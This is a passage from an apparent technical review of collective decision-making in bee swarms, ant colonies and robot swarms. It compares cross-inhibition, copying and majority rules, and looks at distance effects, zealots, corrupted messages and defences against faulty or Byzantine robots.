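A swarm cannot wait indefinitely, so Pais and colleagues suggest that scouts could gradually increase their stop signals until inhibition is strong enough to break a tie even between poor sites. In the example with v = 2, raising σ from 2 to 6 changes the outcome from an even split to 61% against 14%. The swarm then gets a mediocre home, which is better than having none. They proposed this as a strategy that might have evolved, and the 2012 experiments did not test it.

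Starting with weak inhibition also protects the swarm when one site is slightly better. Suppose A has quality 4 and B has quality 3.8. With σ = 2, the equations have a single stable state, with 81% of scouts for A and 13% for B. With σ = 4, they have two, one with 88% for A and the other with 83% for B. Stronger inhibition produces a larger majority but makes a wrong one possible. If the swarm starts at σ = 2 and raises σ later, it will already favor A when the second state appears. The 2016 model of Reina and colleagues supports a similar strategy, in which scouts send few recruitment and stop signals at first and more as time passes. They cite field observations in which recruitment fell over time when the choice was easy and rose overall when it was hard. These observations fit the strategy loosely, but they concern only recruitment, not stop signals.

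All these results assume a well-mixed swarm. Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, designed a version for agents that hear only certain neighbours. Each agent's opinion is a number, positive for A and negative for B, and a parameter sets how much attention the agent gives its neighbours relative to its own inertia. If no information favours either option, the group stays undecided when this parameter is 1 or less and can agree on one option when it is higher. Gray and colleagues proved this for any fixed network in which every agent can influence every other, directly or through a chain. They also gave the agents a rule for raising their attention until they all agree. However, the agents must know how strong each neighbour's opinion is, and a simple robot that broadcasts only the name of one option doesn't provide that information.

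### Is the best option the right standard?

Cross-inhibition is less accurate than copying when the options are close and no outside influence disturbs the agents. Its defenders reply that accuracy is the wrong measure. Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, argue that an animal usually benefits from the value of what it chooses, whether or not something better was available. Laboratory experiments often reward only the correct answer, but an animal that picks a slightly smaller piece of fruit still gets food. When two options are equal, either choice is correct, so the best policy is to take one immediately.

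Under the value standard, how long a group should deliberate depends on how far apart the options are. If a group picks A with probability p after time t, and each unit of time costs c, its expected net reward is

pρA + (1 − p)ρB − ct

Suppose a group could raise p, its probability of choosing the better option, from 60% to 90% by deliberating longer. If the options have qualities of 1 and 0.5, the extra accuracy raises the expected quality of the choice by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the qualities are 1 and 0.95, the gain is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so the group should accept only a tenth as much delay.

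Pirrone and colleagues make an exception for life-or-death decisions, such as whether a foraging animal should flee from a possible predator. The animal can die if it reacts too slowly, and it loses food if it flees from something harmless. They consider a trade-off between speed and accuracy appropriate here, provided it accounts for how harmful each kind of error is. This suggests that the disagreement is partly about which consequences to count, because once the payoffs include death, a fatal error also counts heavily under the value standard.

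The argument about value predicts that if two options both improve while the difference between them stays the same, a decision-maker that cares about value should choose faster, because it has less reason to keep waiting. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* describes this prediction and reports that earlier experiments had found evidence of a trade-off between speed and value. A mechanism that responds only to the difference between the options would not speed up. Biologists could test this in bee swarms by offering them two equally good boxes in some trials and two equally poor ones in others.

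One objection is that a standard based on value can excuse almost any error, because if nobody has measured how much delay harms the group, a defender can assume enough harm to make a hasty mistake look sensible. Work on how bees respond to stop signals illustrates the risk. The basic equations treat the effect of stop signals as proportional to the number of rivals, but real dancers seem to react only after several signals. March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2024), in *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making*, built this into a model with sites of quality 9 and 10. Simulated scouts largely ignored stop signals until a rival site had the support of about 30% of the swarm.

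The swarm then decided faster and with a larger majority, but it chose the better site less often. Both sites could at first gain supporters without inhibition, and whichever reached the threshold sooner began to suppress the other, even if it was the worse site. March-Pons and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile when the options are so close in quality. They scored each rule by multiplying the share of scouts at the better site by the probability of choosing it, then dividing by the decision time. The new rule scored higher than the proportional one in nearly all settings.

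That score depends on a choice about how much time matters. Dividing by time means that halving the decision time fully makes up for halving the probability of choosing the better site. This may be reasonable for bees caught in the rain, but not for a group with hours to spare. The score also leaves out how much worse the other site is, which the value argument relies on. With qualities of 9 and 10, a swarm that picks the better site 80% of the time gets an average quality of 9.8, and dropping to 60% lowers the average by about 2%, to 9.6. If the qualities were 5 and 10, the same drop in accuracy would lower the average by 11%, but the score would not directly reflect the difference.

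A longer deliberation is more worthwhile when the group will keep its choice for longer. If a colony stays in a nest for years, even a 2% loss in quality can outweigh a single hour of deliberation, because the loss lasts as long as the colony stays. Robots that need a meeting place for ten minutes should take the first good one. If researchers report the average quality lost, (1 − p)(ρA − ρB), together with accuracy and decision time, readers can weigh the loss against the delay for themselves.

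Under the value standard, too, an error is acceptable only if the chosen option is nearly as good as the best. A group using cross-inhibition can lock in to an option half as good as the best if most members committed to it before anyone found the better one. That is a failure by either standard, and a fast, united decision makes it harder to correct.

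## Can the worse option win because it is nearer, quicker or found first?

A good nest site far away often competes with a poorer one close by. Being close gives a site three advantages that don't depend on its quality: agents that visit it return sooner (faster sampling), more agents come across it while searching (easier discovery), and the group may learn of it before any other site (an early start). A near site often has all three, as the nearer food patch in the experiment of Reina and colleagues (2015) probably did. The advantages need separate treatment because a decision rule can resist one but not another.

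### Ants on a double bridge

Faster sampling can help a group when time is what matters. In a double-bridge experiment, a bridge with two branches connects an ant nest to a food source. Ants mark their path with pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues described in 1997 how two species, *Linepithema humile* (the Argentine ant) and *Lasius niger*, choose a branch. If the branches are equally long, the first ants choose at random. By chance, a few more take one branch, their pheromone attracts others, and the lead grows.

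If one branch is shorter, it is usually the first to have more pheromone. Suppose two ants leave the nest together, one on each branch, and crossing takes one minute on the short branch and two on the long one. After two minutes, the ant on the short branch is back at the nest and has marked its branch twice, while the other ant has only just reached the food. Ants leaving the nest now find more pheromone on the short branch, and so does the second ant when it starts for home.

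In *L. niger*, however, this effect is only a small part of the explanation. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found in laboratory experiments that a large majority of foragers took the shorter path. Comparing the data with mathematical models, they concluded that U-turns contributed much more than trail laying in both directions. An ant halfway along the long branch often finds that it is heading almost at right angles to its goal and turns back, so these ants combine the trail with their own judgement of direction.

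### Robot teams that find the quicker path

Faster sampling also led the load-carrying robots of Montes de Oca and colleagues (2011) to the shorter path. Three robots form a team, adopt the opinion most of them hold, and take the corresponding path. They cannot join another team until they return. Teams on the short path return sooner, so their members vote more often. This method is called majority rule with differential latency, where latency is the time a team is away. The model predicted that the swarm would choose the quicker action with high probability, and an experiment with robot teams on two paths supported the prediction.

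A simplified calculation shows how much travel time matters. Suppose a large swarm always has a share q of its robots on the road. When a team returns, its members join the waiting robots, and three random waiting robots form the next team. Let s be A's share among the waiting robots, where A is the shorter path. The new team takes A with probability 3s² − 2s³. For the opinions on the road to stay constant, the same fraction of returning teams must support A. For the opinions among the waiting robots to stay constant, that fraction must equal s. So a balance requires

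3s² − 2s³ = s

which holds at 0, ½ and 1. The balance at ½ is unstable and the other two are stable.

Travel times do not appear in this equation, but they affect how many robots of each opinion are on the road. If path B takes twice as long as path A and equal numbers of teams leave for each, B's teams make up two thirds of the traffic. At the unstable balance, A therefore has the support of half the waiting robots but only a third of the travelling ones. Its share of the whole swarm is

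x = ½(1 − q) + q TA/(TA + TB)

where TA and TB are the travel times. With 60% of the robots on the road, x is 40%, so the shorter path can win from a minority. With 15% on the road, x is 47.5% and the advantage nearly disappears. Some robots must always wait, however. If all of them were on the road, a returning team could only re-form with the same three members, and no robot would ever change its opinion.

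Faster sampling thus reduces the initial support that the short path needs to win under majority rule, but it still needs some. If nearly all the robots start out favouring the long path, they stay with it.

### When the shorter path comes too late

Ants can get locked into a long path in the same way. Goss and colleagues (1989) gave Argentine ants a long path to food and added a shorter one after the ants had established a trail. In most trials, the majority of ants kept to the long path. Ants could still sample the short path faster, but Bonabeau and colleagues explain that the ants had already marked the long one too strongly.

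When ants follow trails, a shorter trip does not make up for a late start. In a common model of Argentine ants, the chance of choosing a branch is proportional to the square of 20 plus the number of marks on it. If both branches are new, and the short one has two marks and the long one has one, an ant chooses the short branch with probability 22²/(22² + 21²), or about 52%. This advantage is small, but there is no established trail to oppose it. If the long branch already has 100 marks and the short one has none, the probability is 20²/(20² + 120²), or 2.7%, so about 36 ants take the long branch for every one that takes the short branch. An ant on a path half as long can lay marks twice as often, which is far too little to offset that ratio.

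Evaporation does not get the colony off the long branch either. Ants there keep renewing the trail, so mathematical models predict that they will stay on it for longer than a single deposit of pheromone lasts.

Much depends on the square in the choice rule. With a square, doubling the pheromone on a strong trail makes it almost four times as attractive, much as majority rule gives extra weight to the leading opinion. *Distributed algorithms from arboreal ants for the shortest path problem* models ants that live in trees and forage along a network of branches. These ants are guaranteed to converge on the shortest path only if they travel in both directions, their number on the trail grows over time, and they divide themselves between branches in proportion to the pheromone, without a square. Other choice rules can still lead them to a fairly short path. With a constant flow, the ants converge,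 as they do in the field, on the path with the fewest junctions, which may not be the shortest. A growing flow probably helps because new pheromone comes to outweigh the old.

*L. niger* has another way to avoid getting stuck on the long branch, because its U-turns do not depend on the trail. An ant that turns back from the middle of the long branch can take the short one even if hardly any ant has marked it. According to Bonabeau and colleagues, this lets the species select the short branch systematically. It may be less reliable than they suggest, because other researchers have reported *L. niger* colonies that stayed on a long path after a shorter one became available.

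### A good site far away against a poorer one nearby

On the double bridge, both branches lead to the same food, so the shorter one is better. The choice is harder when the better option takes longer to reach. Whether a shorter trip can then outweigh lower quality depends on the decision rule.

Suppose site A has quality 1 and site B has quality 0.5. A visit to B takes 5 minutes on average, including travel. Robots advertise their site for an average of 10 minutes times its quality, so supporters of A advertise for 10 minutes and supporters of B for 5. How long can a visit to A take before B starts to win?

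Under majority rule in groups of three, A needs more than a third of the advertisers, as the threshold for these qualities requires. A supporter of B spends 5 of every 10 minutes advertising. If a visit to A takes 30 minutes, a supporter of A spends 10 of every 40 minutes advertising. In an evenly split swarm, half of B's supporters and a quarter of A's are then in the nest, so A has exactly a third of the advertisers. If the visit takes any longer, the near site wins although it is only half as good. In general, B starts to win from an even split when

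TA = (ρA/ρB)²(ρB g + TB) − ρA g

where g is the advertising time for a site of quality 1, and TA and TB are now the average times of a visit.

When B is nearly as good as A, a much smaller difference in travel time is enough for B to win. If B has quality 0.9, it starts to win when a visit to A takes 7.3 minutes, less than 1.5 times as long as a visit to B.

In the weighted voter model, by contrast, the distant site, A, has the same chance of winning as when the travel times are equal. A's supporters are seldom in the nest, so other robots seldom copy them. But robots reconsider only at the end of an advertising phase, so A's supporters also seldom have the opportunity to switch, and the two effects cancel exactly. They don't cancel under majority rule, because a robot needs to hear two supporters of a site to switch to it, so the scarcity of A's advertisers hurts A more than the rarer switching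 helps it.

This immunity also prevents the swarm from finding the shorter of two otherwise equal paths, because copying under the same rule favours neither. A rule that does detect the quicker of two equally good options can also prefer a quicker option to a better one.

The immunity also depends on when robots reconsider. Suppose they carry long-range radios and copy a random advertiser at fixed average intervals, even while travelling. Supporters of A are then as likely to reconsider as anyone else, but they still advertise for less of the time if their trips are long enough. If robots reconsider rarely enough to complete several trips in between, A wins only when

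ρA/TA > ρB/TB

so the swarm chooses the site with more quality per minute of travel. The next table gives the duration of a visit to A beyond which B wins, when a visit to B takes 5 minutes.

| Rule | B has quality 0.5 | B has quality 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying after each advertising phase | no limit | no limit |
| Copying at fixed intervals | 10 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Majority of three, evenly split start | 30 minutes | 7.3 minutes |

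All these figures assume a large, well-mixed swarm in which every robot already supports one of the sites. The majority figures also assume that the robots start at different points in their cycles. If they all started by advertising in the nest, A would at first have half of the advertisers instead of a third.

A designer can make majority rule less sensitive to distance by lengthening the advertising phase. With g = 60 minutes instead of 10, a site of quality 0.5 would beat A only if a visit to A took more than 80 minutes. The decision would also take longer.

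Whether it is a mistake to choose a nearer but worse site depends on how often the group must make the trip. A colony moves to a new home once, so a better site is worth a longer journey. Foragers make the trip repeatedly. If a 30-minute trip brings back one unit of food and a 5-minute trip brings back half a unit, the nearer patch yields three times as much per hour of travel. Copying at fixed intervals is therefore roughly the right way to choose between food patches, but the wrong way to choose a nest site.

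### When the near site is easier to find

Copying after each advertising phase keeps slow sampling from putting a distant site at a disadvantage, but the site can still lose because few robots find it. If 95 of 100 searching robots come across the near site B and only five find A, those five eventually win over the swarm in 97% of runs when A is twice as good. When A is 1.14 times as good (r = 1.14), they win over the swarm in only 49% of runs, even if visits to the two sites take the same time.

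An early start causes the same difficulty, because a robot that finds A after the others have settled on B begins as A's only supporter. Under copying, that robot can still win the others over, but under majority rule or cross-inhibition it almost never does.

### Waiting before persuading

An obvious remedy is to let robots search for a while before they influence each other. Talamali, Marshall and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Improving collective decision accuracy via time-varying cross-inhibition*, using 200 simulated Kilobots in a square arena two metres wide. The robots began uncommitted and walked at random, without knowing how many sites there were or where they were.

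A robot that came within 25 cm of a site received a noisy reading of the site's quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, and could commit to it. The better the site, the more likely the robot was to commit and the less likely to abandon it later. Committed robots used cross-inhibition and sent messages more often if their site was better. Like scout bees, recruits had to visit the site and judge it themselves before promoting it.

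With a fixed message rate, the designer had to trade speed against accuracy. In the hard tests, one site had quality 10 and two or five others had quality 9. Many runs were still undecided after two hours when robots seldom sent messages. Sending a hundred times as many made the swarm decide quickly but often wrongly, because the first site that robots found could gain supporters before they had explored the rest.

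Talamali and colleagues therefore made the message rate rise over time. In one version it grew steadily. In the other, robots sent nothing until a set moment and then switched to the maximum rate. A supporter of a site rated v made the switch after

50 × 10/v minutes

so a rating of 10 meant a wait of 50 minutes and a rating of 9 meant about 56. A swarm reached a decision when 80% of the robots supported the same site.

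The sudden switch worked best. In a well-mixed model, which has no physical space, it led to the best site in all 1,000 runs of every test, with 3 to 12 sites. In the simulated arena, with six sites, the swarm chose correctly in at least 93 of 100 runs per setting as long as the inferior sites had at most 90% of the best site's quality. This held even when the readings had a standard deviation of about 2.2, more than twice the difference between a quality of 10 and one of 9. The swarm decided a few minutes after the 50-minute mark, so the timing was also predictable.

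Two features of the design could explain this success, and the tests do not separate their effects. Waiting gives robots time to find all the sites, and supporters of the best site start sending messages earlier. In the tests with a noise variance of 1, about half of the readings for the best site would reach the top of the scale, compared with 16% for each of the others. About half of its supporters would therefore start at minute 50, when most of their rivals were still silent. Testing a version in which all robots switched to sending messages at the same time would show how much waiting achieves alone.

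The waiting time also needs tuning. If robots start sending messages before they have found the options, they lose the benefit of waiting, and if they wait too long, they waste time. The right moment depends on the size of the area and how fast the robots explore it, which a designer may not know in advance. Talamali and colleagues suggest letting each robot estimate the moment, but they did not test this.

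They tested the remedy in an arena where early leads arose by chance. The sites were equally far from the centre and from their immediate neighbours, and the robots began evenly spread, so no site was systematically nearer or easier to find. A lasting difference in discovery would be harder to correct. While the robots are silent, the number of supporters a site has settles at a level proportional to the rate at which robots encounter it times the square of its quality. For qualities of 10 and 9, the squares differ by a factor of 1.23, so if robots encounter the poorer site more than 1.23 times as often as the better one, it has more supporters when the messages begin, however long the robots have waited. The better site can still overtake it, because its supporters start earlier and send more messages. Waiting also doesn't help a site that appears after the messages have reached full strength,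 because its first supporters face the same opposition as they would under a fixed high rate.

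## What happens when some agents are stubborn, faulty or deceived?

The decision rules described so far assume that agents follow them and that messages arrive intact. In a real swarm, a robot with a broken receiver may advertise one option forever, an attacker may reprogram a few robots, and interference may corrupt messages. A handful of such disturbances can prevent lasting agreement in a swarm whose robots copy their neighbours. A swarm that uses cross-inhibition tolerates many more, but it may agree on the worse option.

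### One zealot on each side

A zealot is an agent that advertises one opinion and never changes it. Suppose a group follows the classic voter model, with two equal options, and contains one zealot for A and one for B. Without the zealots, the group would never change its opinion once it agreed unanimously, but with them, any majority can be overturned because someone always advertises the other option.

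Let z be the share of the population that are zealots for A, with an equal share for B, and let xA and xB be the shares of flexible agents that support each option. Flexible agents convert each other equally often in both directions, so on average only encounters with zealots matter:

dxA/dt = z(xB − xA)

If A is ahead, the zealots for B have more agents to convert than the zealots for A do, so A's lead shrinks. An even split is the only stable state.

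Random switching has the same average effect. If every agent spontaneously changes to the other opinion at rate σ, A gains σxB and loses σxA, which gives the same equation with σ in place of z. Reina, Zakir, De Masi and Ferrante use this equivalence in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*. When the options differ in quality, the two effects match only if agents leave A and B at different rates.

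A finite group keeps moving between splits instead of staying at the even one. Suppose there is one zealot on each side and k of the n flexible agents support A. Each of the n − k flexible supporters of B can copy any of A's k flexible supporters or A's zealot, so A gains a supporter at a rate proportional to (n − k)(k + 1). By the same reasoning, when A has k + 1 flexible supporters, it loses one at a rate proportional to (k + 1)(n − k). These rates are equal for every k, so in the long run the group spends the same amount of time at every possible split.

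In a group of 100 with one zealot on each side, at least 75% of the flexible agents therefore agree about half the time, sometimes on A and sometimes on B. With two zealots on each side, this happens about a third of the time, and with ten on each side, about 4%. The effect depends on the number of zealots, not their share of the group, so one on each side would have the same long-run effect in a group of 10,000, although that group would drift more slowly.

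Random switching harms larger groups more. In a group of N agents, a switching rate of σ has about the same effect as σN zealots on each side. If each agent switches spontaneously once for every 200 messages it receives, the effect is like having one zealot per side in a group of 200, or ten per side in a group of 2,000.

### How many zealots can cross-inhibition withstand?

Under cross-inhibition, with two options of quality 1, zealots on both sides change the growth of A's lead to

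d(xA − xB)/dt = (u − z)(xA − xB)

where u is the uncommitted share, as before. The leading side recruits more of the uncommitted agents but also loses more supporters to the other side's zealots. A lead therefore grows as long as u is larger than z. At an even split, a third of the flexible agents are uncommitted, so u = (1 − 2z)/3. This is larger than z if z is below 20%. Since there are zealots on both sides, the group can break a tie until zealots make up 40% of the whole population.

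The majority shrinks well before that limit. The group settles with 86% of the flexible agents on one side when zealots make up 20% of the population, and with 72% when they make up 30%.

Reina and colleagues tested these predictions with 100 Kilobots that chose between two equally good colours, starting from an even split. With 20 zealots, ten for each colour, the 80 flexible robots did not agree within an hour when they copied neighbours, but they soon chose a colour and kept it when they used cross-inhibition. Even with four zealots, copying robots were undecided for most of the hour. With 30 zealots, robots using cross-inhibition often formed a large majority, but it switched colours more than once. This happened below the 40% limit because that limit applies to an infinite population, whereas 70 flexible robots with a smaller majority can switch by chance. The paper shows one run per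 condition, so the tests support the general pattern better than the exact limits.

Although copying is more accurate when one option is better, Reina and colleagues argue that cross-inhibition can earn more reward. Suppose option A is 1.05 times as good as option B, and 20% of the population are zealots, half for each option. Counting the zealots, the equations for copying give 55% support for A and 45% for B. Those for cross-inhibition give either 79% for A or 78% for B. If the group needs 70% support to act, copying earns it nothing, while cross-inhibition earns it at least 95% of the best available reward. This argument comes from the models, and the robot experiment could not test it because the two colours were equally good.

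### One model for three kinds of disturbance

Zakir and colleagues combined zealots, corrupted messages and private sampling in a single model, where a share η of all updates is asocial, meaning unrelated to peers' opinions, and a share β of those favours A. If 10 agents in 100 are zealots, η is 0.1, and if 3 of those 10 support A, β is 0.3. For corrupted messages, η is the chance that a message has been altered, and β is the chance that an altered message supports A. For private sampling, β depends on how easily agents come across each option.

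For copying, their equation simplifies to

dx/dt = (1 − η)(ρA − ρB)x(1 − x) + η(β − x)

where x is the support for A. The first term is the advantage that A gains from its quality. The second pulls x towards β, whatever the agents' peers think. When the options are similar, ρA − ρB is small, so even a small η can outweigh A's advantage.

The equations for cross-inhibition have two versions. In type 1, an agent that receives conflicting asocial information becomes uncommitted, as it would after hearing a peer. In type 2, it switches directly to the other option. Type 2 disrupts the decision more because a direct switch removes a supporter from one side and adds one to the other, changing the lead by two instead of one. Zakir and colleagues found that cross-inhibition produced a clear majority for η up to about 0.4 in type 1 and about 0.17 in type 2.

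The next table gives the stable states for qualities of 1 and 0.9, using type 1 and asocial updates that favour neither option (β = 0.5).

| Asocial updates (η) | Copying: support for A | Inhibition, settled on A: support for A | Inhibition, settled on B: support for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| 10% | 69% | 94% | 93% |
| 20% | 60% | 86% | 83% |
| 30% | 56% | 74% | 64% |

Copying leads to a weak majority for the right option, while cross-inhibition leads to a strong majority that may favour either option. In the simulated test with coloured tiles, copying tolerated somewhat more disturbance when the choice was easier. On a floor that was 55% red, the swarm kept a stable majority for red up to an η of about 0.1, twice the limit for a floor that was 52% red.

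### When the disturbance favours the worse option

Asocial updates do more harm when most of them support B. This can happen without an attack, for instance if the worse option is more common, so that robots sampling privately find it more often. In one set of simulations, 5% of updates were asocial and the quality ratio was 1.09. Copying robots split evenly when about a quarter of the asocial updates favoured A. Robots using cross-inhibition always formed a majority, though sometimes for B.

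In the worst case, all asocial updates favour B. The table shows how many such updates a large swarm can tolerate while keeping 75% support for A, according to the same equations with ρA = 1.

| Quality of B (ratio r) | Copying | Cross-inhibition, type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (1.11) | 2.4% | 13% |
| 0.5 (2.00) | 11% | 15% |

Cross-inhibition has a large advantage only when the options are similar. The figures also assume that the swarm has already settled on A. If it starts evenly split, a smaller disturbance can send it to B.

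Zakir and colleagues checked part of this in their 24 trials with 50 Kilobots. Each trial started with 25 robots supporting each colour and ended when 70% had supported one colour for a minute, or after 20 minutes. The quality ratio was 1.09 or 1.52, and either 50% or 30% of asocial updates favoured the better colour. They ran each combination three times with copying and three times with type 2 inhibition. The final splits were close to the predictions, but three trials per condition are too few to show how often a swarm locks onto the wrong colour. No physical trial used type 1 inhibition, and none had more than half of asocial updates favouring the better colour.

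The model also treats some disturbances as equivalent even though they may differ in practice. For example, a zealot influences the robots around it, while corrupted messages can appear anywhere. Zakir and colleagues warn that such differences can matter in small or spread-out swarms.

### Why some disturbance can help

Under cross-inhibition, a moderate amount of asocial updating can make the group more accurate. Agreement on the worse option, B, normally persists because the few supporters of A find hardly anyone to recruit. When there are zealots on both sides, those for A keep making supporters of B uncommitted and recruit some of them, so A always has some support. With enough zealots, A gains supporters faster than it loses them to inhibition, and agreement on B is no longer stable.

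The zealots for B undermine agreement on A in the same way, but they send fewer messages because their option is worse, so agreement on B collapses first. The table shows when this happens, according to Reina and colleagues' equations, with equal numbers of zealots for each option.

| Quality ratio r | Zealots needed to remove agreement on B | Flexible agents that then support A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 33% of the population | 70% |
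| 1.22 | 24% | 86% |
| 2.00 | 10% | 97% |

This disturbance changes the equations themselves, so that agreement on B is no longer a stable state and even an infinite swarm with no random fluctuations would leave it. Random fluctuations alone can also carry a group from agreement on B to agreement on A, but they can carry it back, since both states still exist. Accuracy is highest at about the point where agreement on B stops being stable, and further disturbance only weakens the majority for A. Zakir, Dorigo and Reina (2024) report that corrupted messages between robots can have a similar benefit.

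The effect would be hard to use deliberately. The right amount of disturbance depends on the quality ratio, which the designer usually doesn't know, and an amount that suits an easy choice is too small for a hard one. The disturbance also must not favour B too strongly. With qualities of 1 and 0.9, if all asocial updates favour B and make up more than about 14% of the total, agreement on A is the state that disappears.

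### Can informed agents outvote zealots?

In *Robot swarm democracy*, De Masi, Prasetyo and colleagues (2021) simulated swarms of 1,000 agents with unequal groups of zealots. Zealots for the better option made up 1.25% of the swarm, and zealots for the worse one made up between 0 and 50%. Informed flexible agents could measure quality and advertised better options for longer, while uninformed ones advertised every option for the same length of time.

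If all flexible agents are uninformed and copy their neighbours, the side with more zealots wins, even if its option is half as good. As with equal groups, copying among flexible agents favours neither option on average, so if exploration is short, they end up divided in proportion to the zealots. With 1.25% zealots for A and 5% for B, only a fifth of the flexible agents support A.

If all flexible agents are informed, A's quality counts on every trip. The mean-field equations, again with short exploration, then predict that the flexible agents split evenly when zealots for B make up about 6% of the swarm at r = 1.1, 21% at r = 1.5 and 35% at r = 2. De Masi and colleagues give 10% as the threshold above which the worse option wins, but this evidently depends on how different the options are.

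A swarm does not need every agent to be informed. Under majority rule, when 5% of agents were zealots for the worse option, B, the better option won at quality ratios of about 1.2 and above if enough agents were informed. With 10% zealots, it won at about 1.4 and above. With 20%, informing more agents made little difference. For this defence, each informed robot needs a quality sensor, and the swarm needs more informed robots when the options are similar.

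The team also tested 20 Kilobots that copied neighbours and 40 that used majority rule, and the results broadly matched the simulations. Under majority rule with few zealots, about 40% of the robots supported the worse option on average. Judging by the model, this average probably combines runs that ended on A with runs that ended on B, so it doesn't describe a typical run.

### Well-connected zealots

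A zealot's position matters when some agents have many more neighbours than others. Njougouo, Tuci and colleagues (2024), in *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem*, simulated 1,000 agents on a network in which most have few connections and a few have very many. Options A and B had qualities of 1 and 0.9, and all zealots supported B. When the zealots were the least-connected agents, it took about 128 of them to bring a swarm of copying agents to full agreement on B. Far fewer were enough to gain B substantial support when the zealots were the best-connected agents.

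Poorly connected zealots hardly affected agents that followed the exact majority of their neighbours, because a few stubborn neighbours seldom change which option has the majority. Even when zealots held the best-connected positions in a very uneven network, most agents supported A, though a sizeable minority supported B.

Njougouo and colleagues also calculated how much better an option would have to be to make up for zealots who support its rival. In their example, every agent could hear every other, and errors in counting votes were slightly larger than under plain copying. Without zealots, 60% of the agents supported A. When 20% of the population became zealots for B, support for A fell to 10%. To restore it to 60%, A's quality would have to rise from 1 to about 2.08.

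### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to use a different decision rule. Michael Crosscombe describes one that works much like cross-inhibition in Robohub's *Robust distributed decision-making in robot swarms* (2017). In tests, 400 Kilobots chose between options with qualities of 9 and 7, while about 10% of the robots malfunctioned by adopting random opinions. All the working robots supported the better option after just over four minutes. With the weighted voter model, the swarm settled sooner, but average support for the better option stayed below 90%.

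Listening to more neighbours also helps. In *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals*, Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024) used mean-field models to compare copying with majority rule under two kinds of attack. In the first, all zealots supported B, and in the second, an additional 5% supported A to keep the swarm undecided. Majority rule was more robust against both, but each agent had to read eight messages per step instead of one.

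In swarms without inhibition, 15% to 20% of the agents could copy a single neighbour, instead of following the majority of their neighbours, without making decisions worse. Adding a minority of majority-rule agents to a swarm made up mostly of copying agents greatly improved its decisions. Majority-rule agents did worse with inhibition than when they switched directly between options.

Two choices in the study favour majority rule. Antonic and colleagues started the swarms almost evenly split, a condition in which that rule does well, and they scored a deadlock as worse than choosing B. The rules could rank differently if the swarms started with a large lead for B.

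Robots with poor sensors can sometimes help limit their own influence. In *Robot Swarms Decide under Perception Errors in Best-of-N Problems*, robots compare their measurements with those of their neighbours, and the swarm gives less weight to robots that classify themselves as inaccurate. The robots must therefore exchange measurements as well as opinions. The method also depends on robots reporting their reliability honestly, which a hacked robot may not do.

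Some researchers use a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can secretly alter, to defend against dishonest robots. Engineers call a robot Byzantine if it behaves harmfully, whether because of a fault or an attack. In *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo used programs that run on such a record to identify and exclude Byzantine robots during a collective decision. When Byzantine robots were present, their swarm did clearly better than one using an existing method.

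Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo added a financial penalty in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023). Robots earn tokens for useful information and lose them for harmful information, and a robot that loses too many can no longer take part. The trade site Rocking Robots reports that this requires more processing power, memory and disk space but hardly affected the robots' performance. But those robots were more capable than Kilobots, and Antonic and colleagues consider such methods incompatible with swarms of minimal robots. The choice of decision rule remains the main protection for those simpler swarms.

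### Which failure to expect from which rule

An attacker would need a different strategy against each rule. A few zealots on each side are enough to stop a copying swarm from deciding. Zakir and colleagues compare this to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a computer system unusable by overloading it. Cross-inhibition is hard to block this way, but if an attacker gives B an early lead, the swarm's own inhibition can preserve it. Majority rule has a similar weakness, since zealots for B need only push the group below the threshold for A. If the attack then stops, a copying swarm can recover as long as A still has supporters, but a swarm using either of the other rules may stay on B.

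Copying also makes trouble easier to notice. If robots report to a human operator, a slim or changing majority is a sign that the options are close or that something is interfering. But a swarm locked onto B by cross-inhibition or majority rule looks the same as one that has chosen correctly. Zakir and colleagues therefore see a use for copying where people can step in or delay is safe. They recommend cross-inhibition for swarms that must act alone and quickly, such as when choosing which fire front to fight first.

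## Does more communication help, and can a group change its mind?

Most of the equations so far assume a well-mixed group, but real agents hear only the peers within range. A longer range brings a group closer to being well-mixed and often speeds up its first decision. It can also stop a group that has settled on one option from moving to a better one.

### Clusters and hubs

As an example, suppose 100 agents stand in a fixed circle and each hears only its two immediate neighbors. Option A has quality 1, option B has quality 0.5, and exploration takes no time. Supporters of A fill one half of the circle and supporters of B fill the other. Agents away from the two borders between the halves hear only the opinion they already hold, so opinions can change only at the borders.

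Under the weighted voter model, A gains an average of half an agent at each border per advertising time g. The 50 supporters of B therefore last about 50g, whereas a well-mixed group would need about 4.6g to decide. With 1,000 agents, the times are 500g and 6.9g. Clusters make the decision time grow in proportion to group size instead of its logarithm.

Clusters do not make copying less accurate, as long as all agents have the same number of neighbours. When a supporter of A and a supporter of B are neighbours, either can copy the other, but the supporter of B reconsiders r times as often. The next switch is therefore towards A with probability r/(1 + r), as in a well-mixed group, so A's chance of winning is the same.

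Majority rule can fail completely in the circle. If each agent counts its own opinion and those of its two neighbours, a supporter of B at a border counts two opinions for B and one for A, so it stays with B. A supporter of A at a border stays with A for the same reason, so the borders never move, however much better A is.

Robots mix their opinions as they move, but slow robots mix them poorly. Talamali (2020) notes in *Simple individual behavioural rules for improving the collective behaviours of robot swarms* that a Kilobot can keep receiving messages from the same few peers for several time steps.

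When some agents have more neighbours than others, the well-connected ones have more influence because more agents can copy them. In the classic voter model, an option's chance of winning equals its supporters' total number of neighbours divided by the total for all agents. Suppose 10 agents have 50 neighbours each and the other 90 have five each. The 10 well-connected agents account for 500 of the total of 950, so if only they support B, it wins 53% of the time.

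### Speed and accuracy on networks

Reina and colleagues also studied how connections affect their adjustable rule. The rule's pooling error, α, ranges from 0 (following the exact majority of votes) to 1 (copying a random vote) and can go higher. As before, supporters of better options vote more often.

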